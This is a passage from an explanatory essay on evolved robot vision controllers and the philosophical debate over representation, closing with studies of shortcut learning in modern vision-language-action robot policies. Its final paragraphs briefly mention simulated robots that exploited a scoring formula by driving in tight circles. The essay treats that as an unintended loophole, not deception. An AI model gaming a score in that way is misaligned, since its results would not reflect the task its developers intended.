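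Some controllers therefore needed only one edge, but about half of the best controllers examined corners instead.

The evidence for these strategies comes mainly from plots of where the retina moved and when the answer changed, which makes the triangle examples hard to interpret. They seem to come from the same controller as the square examples, and that controller answered "triangle" before it had found anything. It could have got every triangle right by keeping that answer unless it found an upright edge. Controllers that began with "square" must have responded to something about the triangle.

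The researchers made each triangle twice as wide as it was high, so that it had the same area as a square of the same height. The 1994 targets had matched in width and height but not in area. No triangle can match a square in all three, so each experiment left one simple measurement as a possible cue. The retina's movements suggest that the Lausanne controllers used edges and corners rather than overall width.

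Kato and Floreano describe the corner strategy as telling right angles from smaller ones, but a triangle with these proportions, twice as wide as it is high, has a right angle at the top and smaller angles only at the two lower corners. The top corner points in a different direction from a square's corners, which the retina could detect because it never rotated.

Marocco and Floreano note that rotating a shape doesn't change its angles, but it doesn't follow that these controllers would recognise a tilted shape, and neither paper reports testing them on one. A square turned through 45 degrees has edges with the same slope as the triangle's, so a controller that relied on slope should classify it as a triangle. James and Tucker later evolved an eye that could rotate as well as move and zoom (*Evolving a Neural Network Active Vision System for Shape Discrimination*).

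Kato and Floreano also trained stationary networks on the whole picture, divided into 192 cells. They used backpropagation, a standard method that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. None did better than chance, even with up to 15 units between input and output. The researchers acknowledge that a different network might have learnt the task.

The moving retina used the same connections wherever it went, while the stationary network had to learn about edges separately in every part of the picture. The comparison therefore does not isolate the benefit of choosing where to look. A convolutional network also avoids this problem, without moving, by applying the same small filters across the whole image.

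### Robots with movable cameras

The group gave a physical robot an easier visual task. Marocco and Floreano used a Koala, a six-wheeled robot about 30 cm wide, with a camera that could turn sideways and tilt up and down. The robot had to keep moving forward in an arena 2 m square without hitting the white walls. The network received a five-by-five grid of brightness values and the camera's two angles. It evolved entirely on the real robot, and each generation took about an hour and a half.

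The camera's field of view could take in the surrounding office, where people came and went, but successful controllers pointed it down at the line between the dark floor and the white wall. As the robot approached a wall, more of the upper half of its view turned white. This slowed the right wheel, and the robot turned right, away from the wall.

Some controllers moved the camera throughout the trial. Others pointed it down and to the left at the start and kept it there, because the robot's own movement was enough to keep the edge in view. Both kinds scored equally well on this task, but the controllers that kept moving the camera disappeared after 12 generations.

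Suzuki and Floreano (2006), in *Evolutionary Active Vision Toward Three Dimensional Landmark-Navigation*, designed a task that a robot could not solve with its camera held at one height. They used a simulated Koala robot in an arena 6 m long. Each end wall had a lower and an upper black square, and the walls differed only in the relative positions of the two squares. The two squares did not fit in the camera's view at the same time. The best controller reached the correct end of the arena in all six trials.

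Like some of the GasNet controllers, this one relied on timing. It found a lower square and then swung the camera up and to the right. If an upper square appeared soon afterwards, the robot drove towards the goal. Otherwise, it went back to looking for a lower square.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the scene and the network. When they moved the upper squares more than 20 cm towards the centre of the wall, the robot could no longer tell the walls apart. They also disabled a unit that came on whenever any part of the retina responded strongly. Without it, the robot reached the goal in only 5 of 20 trials, and only when it had started facing the wall it was looking for. These tests are stronger evidence of which cue the robot used than the plots of the retina's path over triangles and squares.

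The designers had given this controller considerable help. They wired in the unit that detected objects because earlier networks had struggled to respond to a black square wherever it fell on the retina. They also rewarded a robot for reaching the goal only if it had first seen both an upper and a lower square, to avoid rewarding robots that arrived blindly.

### A robot controlled by transistors

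In 2020, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues returned to evolved vision at Sussex in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, using an electronic circuit instead of the neural network. Their chip was a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each containing a transistor with adjustable properties and connections. The genotype used 6,144 bits to configure the chip and another 120 to configure the eye.

The robot's camera pointed up at a cone-shaped mirror, which gave it an all-round view. The researchers deliberately used a poor camera, with washed-out colours and a delay of about 600 milliseconds. The circuit received signals from five filters, each of which compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. Evolution set each filter's pattern, size, position and threshold, and whether it used grey or red values. A single filter could detect an edge, which a single receptive field on the gantry could not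 do.

During evolution, the real chip controlled a simulated robot. The simulator used images that the real robot's camera had taken every 5 cm across the arena. The researchers excluded everything above the arena wall from the filters' view so that the circuits could not depend on objects in the room.

The target was a red sheet of paper next to a black one. Evolution proceeded in three stages, and all ten runs succeeded at every stage. The researchers then tested one controller from each stage ten times on the real robot.

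| Task | Average generations for the stage | Real robot's score as a share of its simulated score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles, without vision | 261 | 95.1% |
| Find the target in an empty arena | 1,228 | 96.3% |
| Find the target in a maze | 5,590 | 93.1% |

These percentages compare fitness scores and are not success rates, so they aren't comparable with the 97.5 per cent of trials in which Jakobi's robot reached the triangle.

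In the empty arena, a robot with a typical controller turned until the target was behind it, then reversed towards it. It also followed a red plastic box that the researchers moved around, which suggests that red mattered more than the pairing of red and black.

The target in the maze was out of sight from more than half the arena. With its visual inputs switched off, the maze robot turned left in a circle of 12 cm radius. When a filter at the front right responded to three white cylinders in the maze, the robot straightened its path. According to Garvie and colleagues, this response and the size of the turning circle were enough to bring the robot to the target reliably. Another filter helped it recognise the target and stay there, and the other three seemed to make only small adjustments.

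The robot still found the target when the researchers moved it or removed part of a barrier. They conclude that the controller used its senses and had not simply learnt a route. They do not report changing the colour of the white cylinders, which would have tested the proposed cue more directly.

### What the circuit analysis could explain

The researchers could not measure voltages inside the chip, so they copied the circuit into a simulator. There they removed cells and fixed transistors permanently on or off, as long as the motor outputs stayed close to the original. They reduced the obstacle-avoiding circuit to ten resistors. When they fixed the same transistors on the real chip, the robot still avoided obstacles, but more slowly and less efficiently.

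The maze circuit was harder to simplify. When all but four of the circuit's transistors were removed or fixed, the robot failed if it started in one quarter of the arena. Reducing the circuit further, to resistors, worked only when the robot started in the quarter containing the target.

The outputs at one point on the route show how little error the behaviour could tolerate. On a scale where 20 is full speed forward, the original circuit's voltages correspond to 5.7 for the left wheel and 5.9 for the right, so the robot drives almost straight. The circuit with fixed transistors gives 7.0 and 8.7, which makes it curve left. The resistor version gives 0.9 and 7.4, which would make the robot pivot around its left wheel, because the real wheels did not turn at values below 5.

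Garvie and colleagues call the method a "first pass" and suspect that the full circuit used changes over time that the simplified versions had lost. They could therefore identify which filters mattered most in the maze, but could not fully explain how the chip turned those signals into movement.

Obstacle-avoiding circuits that had evolved on the top half of the chip failed in all ten runs when the researchers moved them to the bottom half. The circuits depended on physical peculiarities of particular transistors, a dependence that the robot's behaviour had not revealed. Switching between the halves at random during evolution solved the problem, much as Jakobi's random changes between trials had removed unreliable visual cues.

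### How much evolution was free to choose

The designers of these systems made different decisions about what evolution could change.

| System | Fixed by the designers | Left to evolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 gantry robot | At most three receptive fields; equal link strengths | Size and position of the fields; units and links |
| Lausanne retina | Nine cells in a grid; direct connections to the outputs | Connection strengths, and through them gaze, patch size and filtering |
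| Physical Koala | 25 cells in a grid; network layout | Connection strengths, and through them camera and wheel movements |
| Transistor-array robot | Five filters; a grid of 256 cells | Filter settings; transistor properties and connections |

Kato and Floreano kept their cells in a regular grid because they thought it would make relationships between neighbouring parts of the image easier to use. There were no units between the cells and the outputs, so each output depended on a weighted sum of brightness values and the network's previous outputs. A network like this is largely limited to simple patterns such as edges and corners. Evolution determined which patterns the controllers used and how they moved the retina to find them, but much of the patterns' simplicity came from the design.

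Evolution also determined how finely the retina sampled the picture, and the retina nearly always used the largest patches. These let it cover more of the picture and find the shape sooner with the same number of inputs. When the researchers included shapes only 5 pixels high, the best controllers used smaller patches almost 100 times as often.

The maze robot relied mainly on two of its five filters, but like the 1994 controller, it could not evolve more inputs than its designers allowed. Jakobi and colleagues' networks could add inputs, so their two-pixel strategies are better evidence that evolution itself favoured a small set of cues.

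## Whether the robots perceived shape

People who agree on how the 1994 controller worked can still disagree about whether it perceived a shape, partly because they differ on what the task was and partly because they differ on what the word "perceive" requires. One view is that the controller took a shortcut, because it responded to a slanted edge rather than to the property of being a triangle. Another is that it did the task it was given, since no one had scored it on triangles in general. A third view is that perception always consists of couplings between movement and sensation like the robot's, so there is no other "real" perception that the robot lacks.

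### What the task asked for

Whether the robots took a shortcut depends on what property the designers had in mind, since a shortcut uses some other cue. Shape does not appear in the fitness function. Harvey and colleagues define it by the robot's distances from "target-1" and "target-2", and note in passing that target-1 is the triangle in this case. They could have used the same formula with a white circle and a white star. They also presented the tiny vision system as a success, because it showed how little such a task needs.

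The narrow-target robots that chased reflected light had clearly taken a shortcut. Their designers wanted them to reach a white target, but they failed from new starting positions. The triangle controller behaved consistently from many new starting positions near the far wall, and at least in those tests it did what its designers had scored it on.

The objection that the robots used a shortcut is stronger against some descriptions of the controller than others. If a robot "categorises" triangles, a reader will expect it to accept other triangles too. Selection could not favour or penalise that ability, because every controller was tested with the same triangle and the same rectangle, both white and upright. The paper triangle was also the target with the leaning edge, the narrower top and the smaller area, so a controller that relied on any of these features could score as well as one that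 recognised triangles.

Jason Noble later returned to the problem of explaining artificial agents in a paper with de Pinedo-Garcia. They draw on biology's distinction between the mechanism behind a behaviour and the function for which it evolved. Their example of explanation by function is telling a child that a can-opener opens cans. The triangle controller's function was to reach one sheet of paper and avoid another, and its mechanism was a comparison of two brightness values. Someone who calls the controller a shortcut and someone who calls it a success may therefore be answering different questions, the first about mechanism and the second about function.

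### Cliff and Noble's argument

The idea that perceiving a shape must involve more than this owes much to David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) strongly influenced research on machine vision. Marr concluded that the main purpose of vision is to work out the shapes and positions of things from images. In his scheme, a visual system first records where brightness changes, then estimates the depth and orientation of the visible surfaces, and finally builds a three-dimensional model of the object. The system can then compare this model with stored shapes. By Marr's standard, the triangle robot did not perceive shape, because its network built no model of either target.

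Cliff and Noble question that standard. They accept that an engineer could easily design a controller that uses internal models for such a task. But as far as they knew in 1997, no analysis of an evolved visual robot, including this one, had found a network that represented its surroundings and then reasoned from that representation.

They illustrate the point with a thought experiment adapted from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Two wheeled robots each have a light sensor and a motor on either side, with a sealed box in between. When a lamp comes on, one robot turns to face it and speeds up until they collide, while the other turns away, slows down and stops. Each box contains only two wires with amplifiers, though an engineer might guess that it held circuits that compare the sensor signals with stored values and issue commands. Nothing in either robot stands for a lamp. In the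 first robot the wires cross, so a lamp on the left speeds up the right wheel and turns the robot towards the light. In the second, each sensor drives the motor on its own side, so the robot turns away.

Cliff and Noble use an argument by Inman Harvey to say what would count as a representation. Harvey treats "represent" as a relation between four things, in which Q uses P to represent R to S. English writers use the letters "mast" to represent part of a ship to English readers, while Serbo-Croat writers use the same letters to represent ointment or fat to theirs. A researcher can say that activity in unit 1 represents white paper, because the researcher is Q and other researchers are S. But for the activity to represent white paper to the robot, some part of the network has to be the reader. That part becomes a homunculus, a small agent inside the agent, and its reading needs explaining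 in turn.

Cliff and Noble also require that a representation can be wrong, and they say that nothing in these machines can be. The triangle robot tends to set off towards the rectangle, but its signals are accurate when it does, since field 2 is on white paper and field 1 is on dark wall. In the published analysis, no unit's activity distinguishes the triangle from anything else that produces the same two values. An observer can say that the robot mistook the rectangle for the triangle only by describing it as looking for triangles.

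Most of the people who built these robots, including Cliff, doubted that the idea of representation was useful. Cliff and Noble therefore ask whether the researchers found no representations because they had a vested interest in not finding any, and how anyone would recognise a representation if evolution did produce one. They call for an operational definition, a procedure that an independent person could use to establish whether a system uses representations. Until researchers agree on one, they write, arguments for or against a role for representations in evolved vision are unsound.

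This last point is hard to reconcile with their unqualified claim, earlier in the paper, that the evolved machines use no representations. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that no one had found an explicit model of the kind Marr described. That claim is convincing for a controller with ten active units, whose main pathways Harvey and colleagues had traced.

### Other tests for representation

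In *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami define representation in a way that researchers can apply. They count an internal state as a representation only if it carries information about the environment beyond what the sensors currently provide. Such a state can guide an agent when its sensors provide nothing, and it can also be wrong, as Cliff and Noble require.

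This definition gives different results for different Sussex controllers. In the 1994 analysis, the current brightness of the two fields explains each movement, so the controller has no representation of the target unless timing mattered more than the analysis suggests. The GasNet controller that stopped using its camera seems to have one, because its unit 7 stayed on after the light had gone. That stored state could be false, but it recorded only that the lower pixel had detected white well before the upper one, which is much less than a representation of a triangle.

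Michael Wheeler, a philosopher who had worked in the same school at Sussex as the robot's makers, approached the question through the causes of behaviour. In *For Whom the Bell Tolls?* he argued that there were good reasons to doubt explanations of such agents in terms of representations. In *Friends Reunited?* (2005), he thought this kind of robotics was no longer "the bitter enemy" of such explanations, though evolutionary robotics still posed two challenges to them.

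One of these is nontrivial causal spread, which occurs when factors outside the nervous system produce the kind of flexible behaviour that people usually credit to representations. The triangle robot fits this description well. Its network supplied a rule about when to drive forward, but the rule distinguished the two targets only because of where the fields pointed, how the robot turned and how the paper's edges sloped.

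In *Two threats to representation* (2001), Wheeler responds to this challenge by arguing that a neural system can still be representational if it produces at least some of the flexibility itself and meets two further conditions, arbitrariness and homuncularity. Roughly, arbitrariness means that a signal matters for the information it carries, so a different signal could have done the same job. Homuncularity means that the system divides into parts that pass information to one another. Wheeler therefore requires something like the inner reader that Harvey treats as a warning sign.

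The triangle controller might meet these conditions to a small degree. Unit 4 relays the signal from field 2, and a veto from unit 0 can block that signal, which looks like one part of a network using information from another. But the information is only about brightness in one direction, and the network never combines it into a representation of a shape.

Wheeler's other challenge, continuous reciprocal causation, is harder to answer. It arises when what each component contributes depends heavily on the others and keeps changing, so the system has no stable parts to send or receive information. The Sussex network that timed the top of the target without using gas may be a small example, since its three timing units all affected one another. Wheeler ends the 2001 paper by discussing the bet that biological nervous systems do not work this way.

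Wheeler had also proposed a looser notion of representation with Andy Clark in *Genic representation* (1999). They compare neural states with genes. A gene produces a bodily trait only together with many other causes, but biologists can still call it a gene for that trait if they take the organism's normal surroundings for granted. By analogy, one could say that the network state keeping the robot driving forward represented the triangle in the arena where the controller had evolved. The claim would hold only there, because in a room with other leaning shapes the same state might accompany any of them.

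### Perception as a way of acting

Researchers who study active perception would object to looking for the robot's perception inside its network. Tuci, Massera and Nolfi (2009), in *Active categorical perception in an evolved anthropomorphic robotic arm*, summarise their approach as the idea that "perceiving is a way of acting" and not a process in which the brain constructs an internal representation of the world. On this view, the triangle robot can't be faulted for telling the targets apart by sweeping its view across them.

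Some of Cliff and Noble's examples from biology support this position. Flies that chase others of their own species will also chase flies of other species, distant birds, and thrown peas. A diving gannet can hit the sea at 24 metres a second. It has to fold its wings before impact to avoid breaking them, but if it folds them too early it can no longer steer towards the fish. The evidence suggests that it times the fold by a simple measurement of the image. As the bird approaches the water, points in its view move outwards from a centre. At a steady speed, dividing a point's distance from that centre by the rate at which it moves outwards gives the time left. If a point is 10 degrees out and moving at 20 degrees a second, impact is about half a second away, whatever the bird's height.

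The robot's use of a cue does not by itself show that it perceived nothing. If relying on a cue ruled out perception, a fly could not perceive another fly and a gannet could not perceive that the water was close, which is too strict a standard. But because flies also chase peas, a chase does not show that the fly perceives its target's species. Similarly, even if the robot's coupling of movement and sensation counts as perception, that does not settle what it perceived. The tests and the wiring together support the claim that it was sensitive to a difference in outline between two particular targets, but not the claim that it perceived triangles.

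Tuci and his co-authors tested this. Their simulated arm had to tell a sphere from an ellipsoid by touch, although the ellipsoid's longest radius was only 20 per cent greater than the sphere's. During evolution, the ellipsoid's orientation fell within one of four 20-degree ranges, which together covered 80 of the 180 possible degrees. The researchers then tried the three best controllers at every whole degree. Each round had 720 trials, half of them with the sphere, and they repeated it five times with different sensor noise. A controller that worked only at the orientations it had evolved with would have failed in the gaps between them. The researchers concluded that evolved controllers could solve the task effectively.

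Cliff and Noble defend simple robots and also reject the suggestion that more complex tasks will need representations. *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a review on the philosophy blog *Brains*, calls a similar inference by the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin "a straightforward non sequitur". The reviewer argues that some simple abilities may need no representations, but it doesn't follow that most of cognition can do without them, and adds that explanations without representations had so far failed to extend to sophisticated abilities. The triangle robot can't help settle that dispute, because two brightness values were enough for its task.

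### Shapes that could settle what the robot responded to

Tests with a few other white paper shapes would have shown whether the controller responded to triangles or to part of their outline. The two-point example used earlier suggests what to expect. In that example, field 2 samples the wall 5 cm above the bottom of the paper, and field 1 samples it 15 cm above the bottom and trails field 2 by 2 cm. The robot turns left, so it meets the right-hand side of a target first, and it drives forward only while field 2 alone is on white.

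Suppose the triangle is upside down. At height h, each edge is now this far from the midline:

10.5 × h / 29.5 cm

This gives 1.8 cm at the lower point and 5.3 cm at the upper one. If the points were in line, the upper one would reach the paper about 3.6 cm before the lower one. Its 2 cm lag reduces this lead to 1.6 cm, but field 1 still reaches white first. It also leaves last, so field 2 is never on white alone, and the robot should keep turning and never approach.

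That result would show that the controller did not respond to triangles in general, but it would not count against the controller's success at its original task, in which the triangle always stood on its base.

The same method gives predictions for other targets. A leaning parallelogram, made by sliding the top of the rectangle 10.5 cm to one side, is especially useful because its sides slope but its height, area and width at every level are the same as the rectangle's.

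| Target | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted triangle | Field 1 alone, 1.6 cm | Both, 3.6 cm | Field 1 alone, 5.6 cm |
| Parallelogram leaning left | Field 2 alone, 5.6 cm | Both, 15.4 cm | Field 1 alone, 5.6 cm |
| Parallelogram leaning right | Field 1 alone, 1.6 cm | Both, 19.4 cm | Field 2 alone, 1.6 cm |
| Triangle with its left half covered | Field 2 alone, 5.6 cm | Both, 3.2 cm | Field 1 alone, 2.0 cm |

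The parallelogram leaning left has the same 5.6 cm opening as the original triangle, so the robot should set off towards it just as readily. As the robot got closer and both points moved onto the paper, it should stop approaching, because field 2 would come off the far side first. The mirror image of this parallelogram has only a narrow opening at the far edge. A controller that responded to triangularity would approach the inverted triangle and ignore both parallelograms.

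The parallelogram also shows that, at least in this example, the robot's approach depends on more than a slanted edge. The slanted edge starts the approach, but the robot can keep correcting its course only because the triangle also narrows from the other side.

Covering half of the triangle with card would be of limited use as a test. If both the card and the wall were dark, the camera would receive the same image as from a right-angled triangle, and a person would have no reason to think that anything was hidden. The card would have to stand out from the wall, in mid-grey for example, but its brightness would then affect the two fields.

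All these predictions depend on the assumed positions of the fields. For instance, if the upper point trailed by more than about 3.6 cm, field 2 would reach the inverted triangle first and the robot might set off towards it. The Sussex group reported no trials of the triangle controller with any of these shapes.

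## What inspection revealed that behaviour did not

The predictions about inverted triangles and leaning parallelograms depend on knowing which field has to be bright before the robot drives forward. The Sussex group learnt this by tracing the network. Post hoc analysis (the study of a finished controller by tracing its wiring and testing its responses) was needed to explain part of how the robot told its targets apart, but several important findings came from the genotypes and from tests in new conditions.

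### Reading the genotype

Anyone who knew the encoding could decode the vision chromosome and draw the three receptive fields on the camera's view before the robot moved. They could also decode the network chromosome and draw the full wiring diagram.

The genotype doesn't show which of these parts matter. Nothing in its 24 bits marks field 3 as unused. The simulated controller C2 had a symmetrical pair of photoreceptors but steered with only the right one, and someone reading its genotype would have had no reason to suspect this.

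The genotype was easy to read because the encoding was simple. Harvey and colleagues planned to replace it with one in which a developmental process builds the network from the genotype. The receptors' positions might then have been hard to find without building the network first.

### Testing in new conditions

The group found the controllers' weaknesses by running them, without having to inspect the networks. Trials at different times of day showed that the controllers depended on the light, and moving the start or the target showed that some of them chased reflections. A behavioural test also corrected a mistake the group had made about C2 despite having the complete wiring diagram.

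Another advantage of tests is that an experimenter can apply the same one to many controllers. Tracing a network takes much longer. Cliff and colleagues describe the simulated controllers they analysed as "two (of many)". In the gantry work, the group tried several narrow-target controllers on the moving cylinder but published the wiring of only one.

Training conditions can also rule out cues. The random changes in Jakobi's gantry simulation made it very unlikely that a successful controller used the ceiling to steer, whatever its wiring. But those changes could not show which of the remaining cues a controller used, and the later Sussex networks had at least two strategies for comparing pixels.

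### What only the wiring could show

The table lists the main discoveries about the Sussex controllers. The last column indicates whether someone could have made the same discovery by only controlling the network's inputs and recording its outputs.

| Discovery | How the researchers made it | Possible with a sealed box? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the three fields pointed | Genotype | Yes, slowly, by moving a small white patch around the view |
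| Some controllers chased reflections | New starts and a moving target | Yes |
| The triangle controller ignored field 3 | Wiring | Yes, by varying only that input |
| It drove forward when field 2 was bright and field 1 dark | Wiring | Yes, by feeding in brightness values |
| Former touch inputs helped it steer by vision | Wiring | No |
| A disconnected touch input supplied noise for the tracker's search | Wiring and unit activity | No |
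| One GasNet controller stopped using its camera | Wiring | Yes, by removing the triangle partway through a trial |

The rule that connected the receptors to the motors is in the "yes" rows. Three fields with 16 brightness levels each give 16³ = 4,096 possible inputs. At one second per input, someone could have recorded the motor response to all of them in a little over an hour, and the results would have clearly shown the asymmetry between fields 1 and 2.

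That shortcut works only if the response depends on the current view alone. If it also depends on the previous view, the experimenter has 4,096², or about 16.8 million, ordered pairs to try, which would take 194 days. The GasNet controller's response depended on several time steps, and an experimenter who did not already suspect this would have had little reason to try the right sequences. Smith and colleagues could predict what would mislead the controller because they had traced its wiring first.

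Inspecting the network was strictly necessary only for discoveries about mechanism, such as the veto that silenced one motor output and the reuse of the touch inputs. For discoveries about cues, it helped the researchers decide which of many possible tests were worth doing. Explaining the role of the sloping edge required the rule from the wiring, the positions of the receptors' visual fields from the genotype, and the geometry of the paper shapes.

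### Robot arms that followed the camera's viewpoint

Vision-language-action models are the nearest modern equivalents of the gantry controllers. These networks take camera images and a written instruction and control the movements of a robot, usually an arm. Developers start with a model that has already learnt to connect pictures with text, then train it further on recorded demonstrations. Roboticists call the resulting controller a policy.

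Several recent studies have found shortcut learning in robot policies. Researchers had described it in image classifiers years earlier, and Robert Geirhos and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2020.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues trained a policy called π0 on two sets of demonstrations with a real robot arm. In one set, the camera was always at viewpoint A while the arm carried out instruction C. In the other, the camera was always at viewpoint B while the arm carried out instruction D. When the researchers gave instruction D with the camera at viewpoint A, the arm carried out C.

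The policy succeeded in only 20 per cent of such tests. Its shortcut score was 0.6, based on human ratings of how far it did the task that matched the viewpoint. When the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, the shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 75 per cent.

Xing and colleagues had built that correlation into the data themselves. They also report an unplanned case, in which three policies were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. The policies had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. All three consistently picked up a coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection. The failure was obvious, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not identify which features of the scene the policies had relied on.

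Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, planted cues in the training data and then crossed them with the instructions. In simulation, each of two tasks had its own camera viewpoint. A real two-armed robot had to put a cup on the left or the right. During training, purple cups always went left and green cups always went right. In a second version, a blue towel also lay in the background of every purple-cup demonstration. The table gives results from before the researchers applied their remedy. SmolVLA is a small policy, and SmolVLA-V1 is the same design with an older vision-language model.

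| Policy | Planted cue | Success with familiar pairings | Success with crossed pairings | Followed the cue when crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | Viewpoint | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| SmolVLA, simulated | Viewpoint | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, real | Cup colour | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, real | Colour and towel | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| SmolVLA-V1, real | Cup colour | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
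| SmolVLA-V1, real | Colour and towel | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The most striking result is in the bottom row, where the policy was perfect on familiar pairings and followed the cue on every crossed one. But the sample is small, with one trained network and 40 crossed trials, whereas the simulated results are averages over three trained copies of each policy.

Failure in a new scene is not enough to identify a shortcut. In the second row, SmolVLA mostly failed when the viewpoint changed, but it never went for the wrong object.

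Gerigk and colleagues then cut off the image from the part of each network that produces movements, one layer at a time, and measured whether that part's internal state moved closer to the instructed task or to the task that matched the cue. In the early layers, visual information pushed the state towards the task that matched the cue. Later layers in SmolVLA used the instruction to push it back, but this correction was weak or absent in the policies prone to shortcuts. The analysis explained how the cue took effect, but the researchers already knew what the cue was because they had planted it.

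### When behaviour left two explanations

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used internal analysis to settle a question that they could not settle from the arm's behaviour. They tested six policies that had learnt to pick up named objects in simulation, swapping the positions of the requested object and another one. Five policies almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, a successor to π0, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

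A second behavioural test distinguished policies that responded to the scene from those that responded to the instruction. The researchers kept the scene the same but asked for a different object. Three policies still went to the location used in the scene's original task, so they were responding to the scene. π0, π0.5 and a third related policy mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training, so they were responding to the instruction, which had become tied to a location. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the word "red" triggered a learnt downward movement even when the red object was at the top.

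It remained unclear whether π0.5 could locate the moved object. The part of the network that produces movement can read the instruction directly, or it can read the processed image, which the instruction can also influence. Zhang and colleagues blocked each of these routes in turn. They used a stricter count that excluded ambiguous reaches, by which the intact network succeeded 29 times in 200.

π0.5 never reached the moved object when the route through the image was blocked, but it reached the object 64 times when the direct route was blocked. The network could therefore locate the object and was using that information, but the direct route usually overrode it. In the original scenes, where both routes led to the same place, the policy still reached its target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked.

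The rise to 64 is better evidence than the drop to zero. Blocking a route can reduce the number of successful reaches simply by damaging the network, but it is hard to see how damage could double them. The researchers also used the finding to build a correction that strengthens the first route's effect and subtracts the second's. It raised the success rate on a set of tasks with moved objects from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent without retraining.

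π0 behaved much like π0.5 but gave a different result, because blocking either route produced no reaches to the moved object. The simulated controllers C1 and C2 had likewise arrived at the same place by different means. Zhang and colleagues write of such failures that "the behavior alone does not tell us which" explanation is correct.

In all three studies, changed test scenes revealed that something was wrong, and any internal analysis came afterwards. Most of the Sussex evidence follows the same pattern. Inspecting the wiring was most useful when a test result had more than one possible explanation.

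Internal interventions can mislead too. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded the internal activity of the robot policy π0.5 during one task and inserted it while the policy attempted another. The simulated arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. In tests with a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position and inserted the recorded activity. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials.

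They conclude that such policies store movements tied to fixed coordinates, but the experiment shows only that the network can be made to replay such a movement. It doesn't show that the network normally works that way, since without the insertion the real arm went to the object's new position.

### From ten units to billions of parameters

No work in the AI safety literature seems to cite the Sussex robots, so the comparison with trained networks is an inference from the two sets of experiments. Inman Harvey, who helped build the gantry robot, has written about AI and existential risk. In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, Harvey (2024) compares two broad traditions of AI research and credits the one that includes artificial life with making deep learning possible.

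The comparison rests on how the networks were produced. Evolution kept the gantry controllers that scored well, while training adjusts a robot policy until its movements match the demonstrations. Neither process checks why a network produced the right movement, so if two cues lead to the same movement throughout training, a network scores the same whether or not it uses the one the designers had in mind.

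Xing and colleagues put a number on this. They consider two sets of demonstrations that have no tasks and no viewpoints in common, and measure how well the viewpoint predicts the task on a scale from 0 to 1:

4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two sets, measured as entropy in bits. If each set has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint identifies the task perfectly. If each set has two equally common tasks and two equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 1 bit, so C is 4 and the result is 0.5.

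The narrow-target experiment at Sussex was like the first of these. The target and the patches of reflected light were always in the same places. Jakobi's random changes broke the link between the two, just as the third object did for π0.

The formula assumes that tasks and viewpoints vary independently within each set. In one simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten, but no two tasks shared a viewpoint. The policy's success in new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero, because the added variety had only given the network more cues to memorise.

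These policies are more like the robots that chased reflections than the triangle controller. The triangle controller did the task it was scored on, whereas a policy that goes by the camera's viewpoint fails to follow its instruction, as roboticists want it to.

The triangle controller had ten active units and at most three brightness values as input, while the six policies that Grant and colleagues studied have between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. The last stage of the triangle experiment took about 1,800 trials in one room with two paper targets. The Open X-Embodiment dataset alone has over a million episodes. A small network may rely on a crude cue because it lacks the capacity for anything better. That can't explain the behaviour of π0.5, because it had the better information, but another signal overrode it.

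A network's prior training also matters. Gerigk and colleagues gave different policies the same demonstrations, and in the viewpoint test π0 followed the cue 99 per cent of the time while the much smaller SmolVLA never did. Policies also vary in how much they need the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that the policies tested kept a high success rate on a standard set of simulated tasks without the instruction. Grant and colleagues found that one policy still succeeded 96 per cent of the time on a group of such tasks without an instruction, while π0.5 fell to 31.6 per cent on the same group. Modern policies vary too much for anyone to predict what a particular one will do from a 1994 controller.

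The Sussex researchers could test whether a unit mattered by deleting it and running the robot again. This test is less reliable in large networks, because many parts can carry the same information. Grant and colleagues used a second network to break the policies' activity down into simpler features. Depending on the policy, removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task they tried. A feature whose removal has no effect may still be one of several that do the same job.

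Finding information in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. As a remedy, Gerigk and colleagues trained π0 in a way that made the visual cue an unreliable guide to the task. π0 stopped following the viewpoint, but a simple classifier could still read the task from the network's visual signals. Similarly, the signal from field 3 of the triangle controller entered the network throughout every trial but had no effect on the robot.

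The Sussex robots are therefore weak evidence about how often modern networks use unintended cues. The recent studies are better evidence, though in at least two of them the researchers had planted the correlations they found. The Sussex work does explain the robots' behaviour almost all the way from the camera to the wheels, which nobody has yet done for a policy the size of π0.5.

### Using a cue and gaming a score

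None of this is evidence that the networks were trying to deceive anyone. The gantry controllers had no information about their scores, so they could not choose movements to raise them. In Xing and colleagues' tests, π0 followed the viewpoint, which had matched the demonstrations in training but made the policy fail in the new scenes.

A network can also exploit a loophole in the scoring formula without intending to. Some early simulated robots scored well on distance and brightness by driving in tight circles, which did not require vision and was not what the researchers wanted. Selection favoured these robots because of their scores, so their networks did not have to represent the formula.

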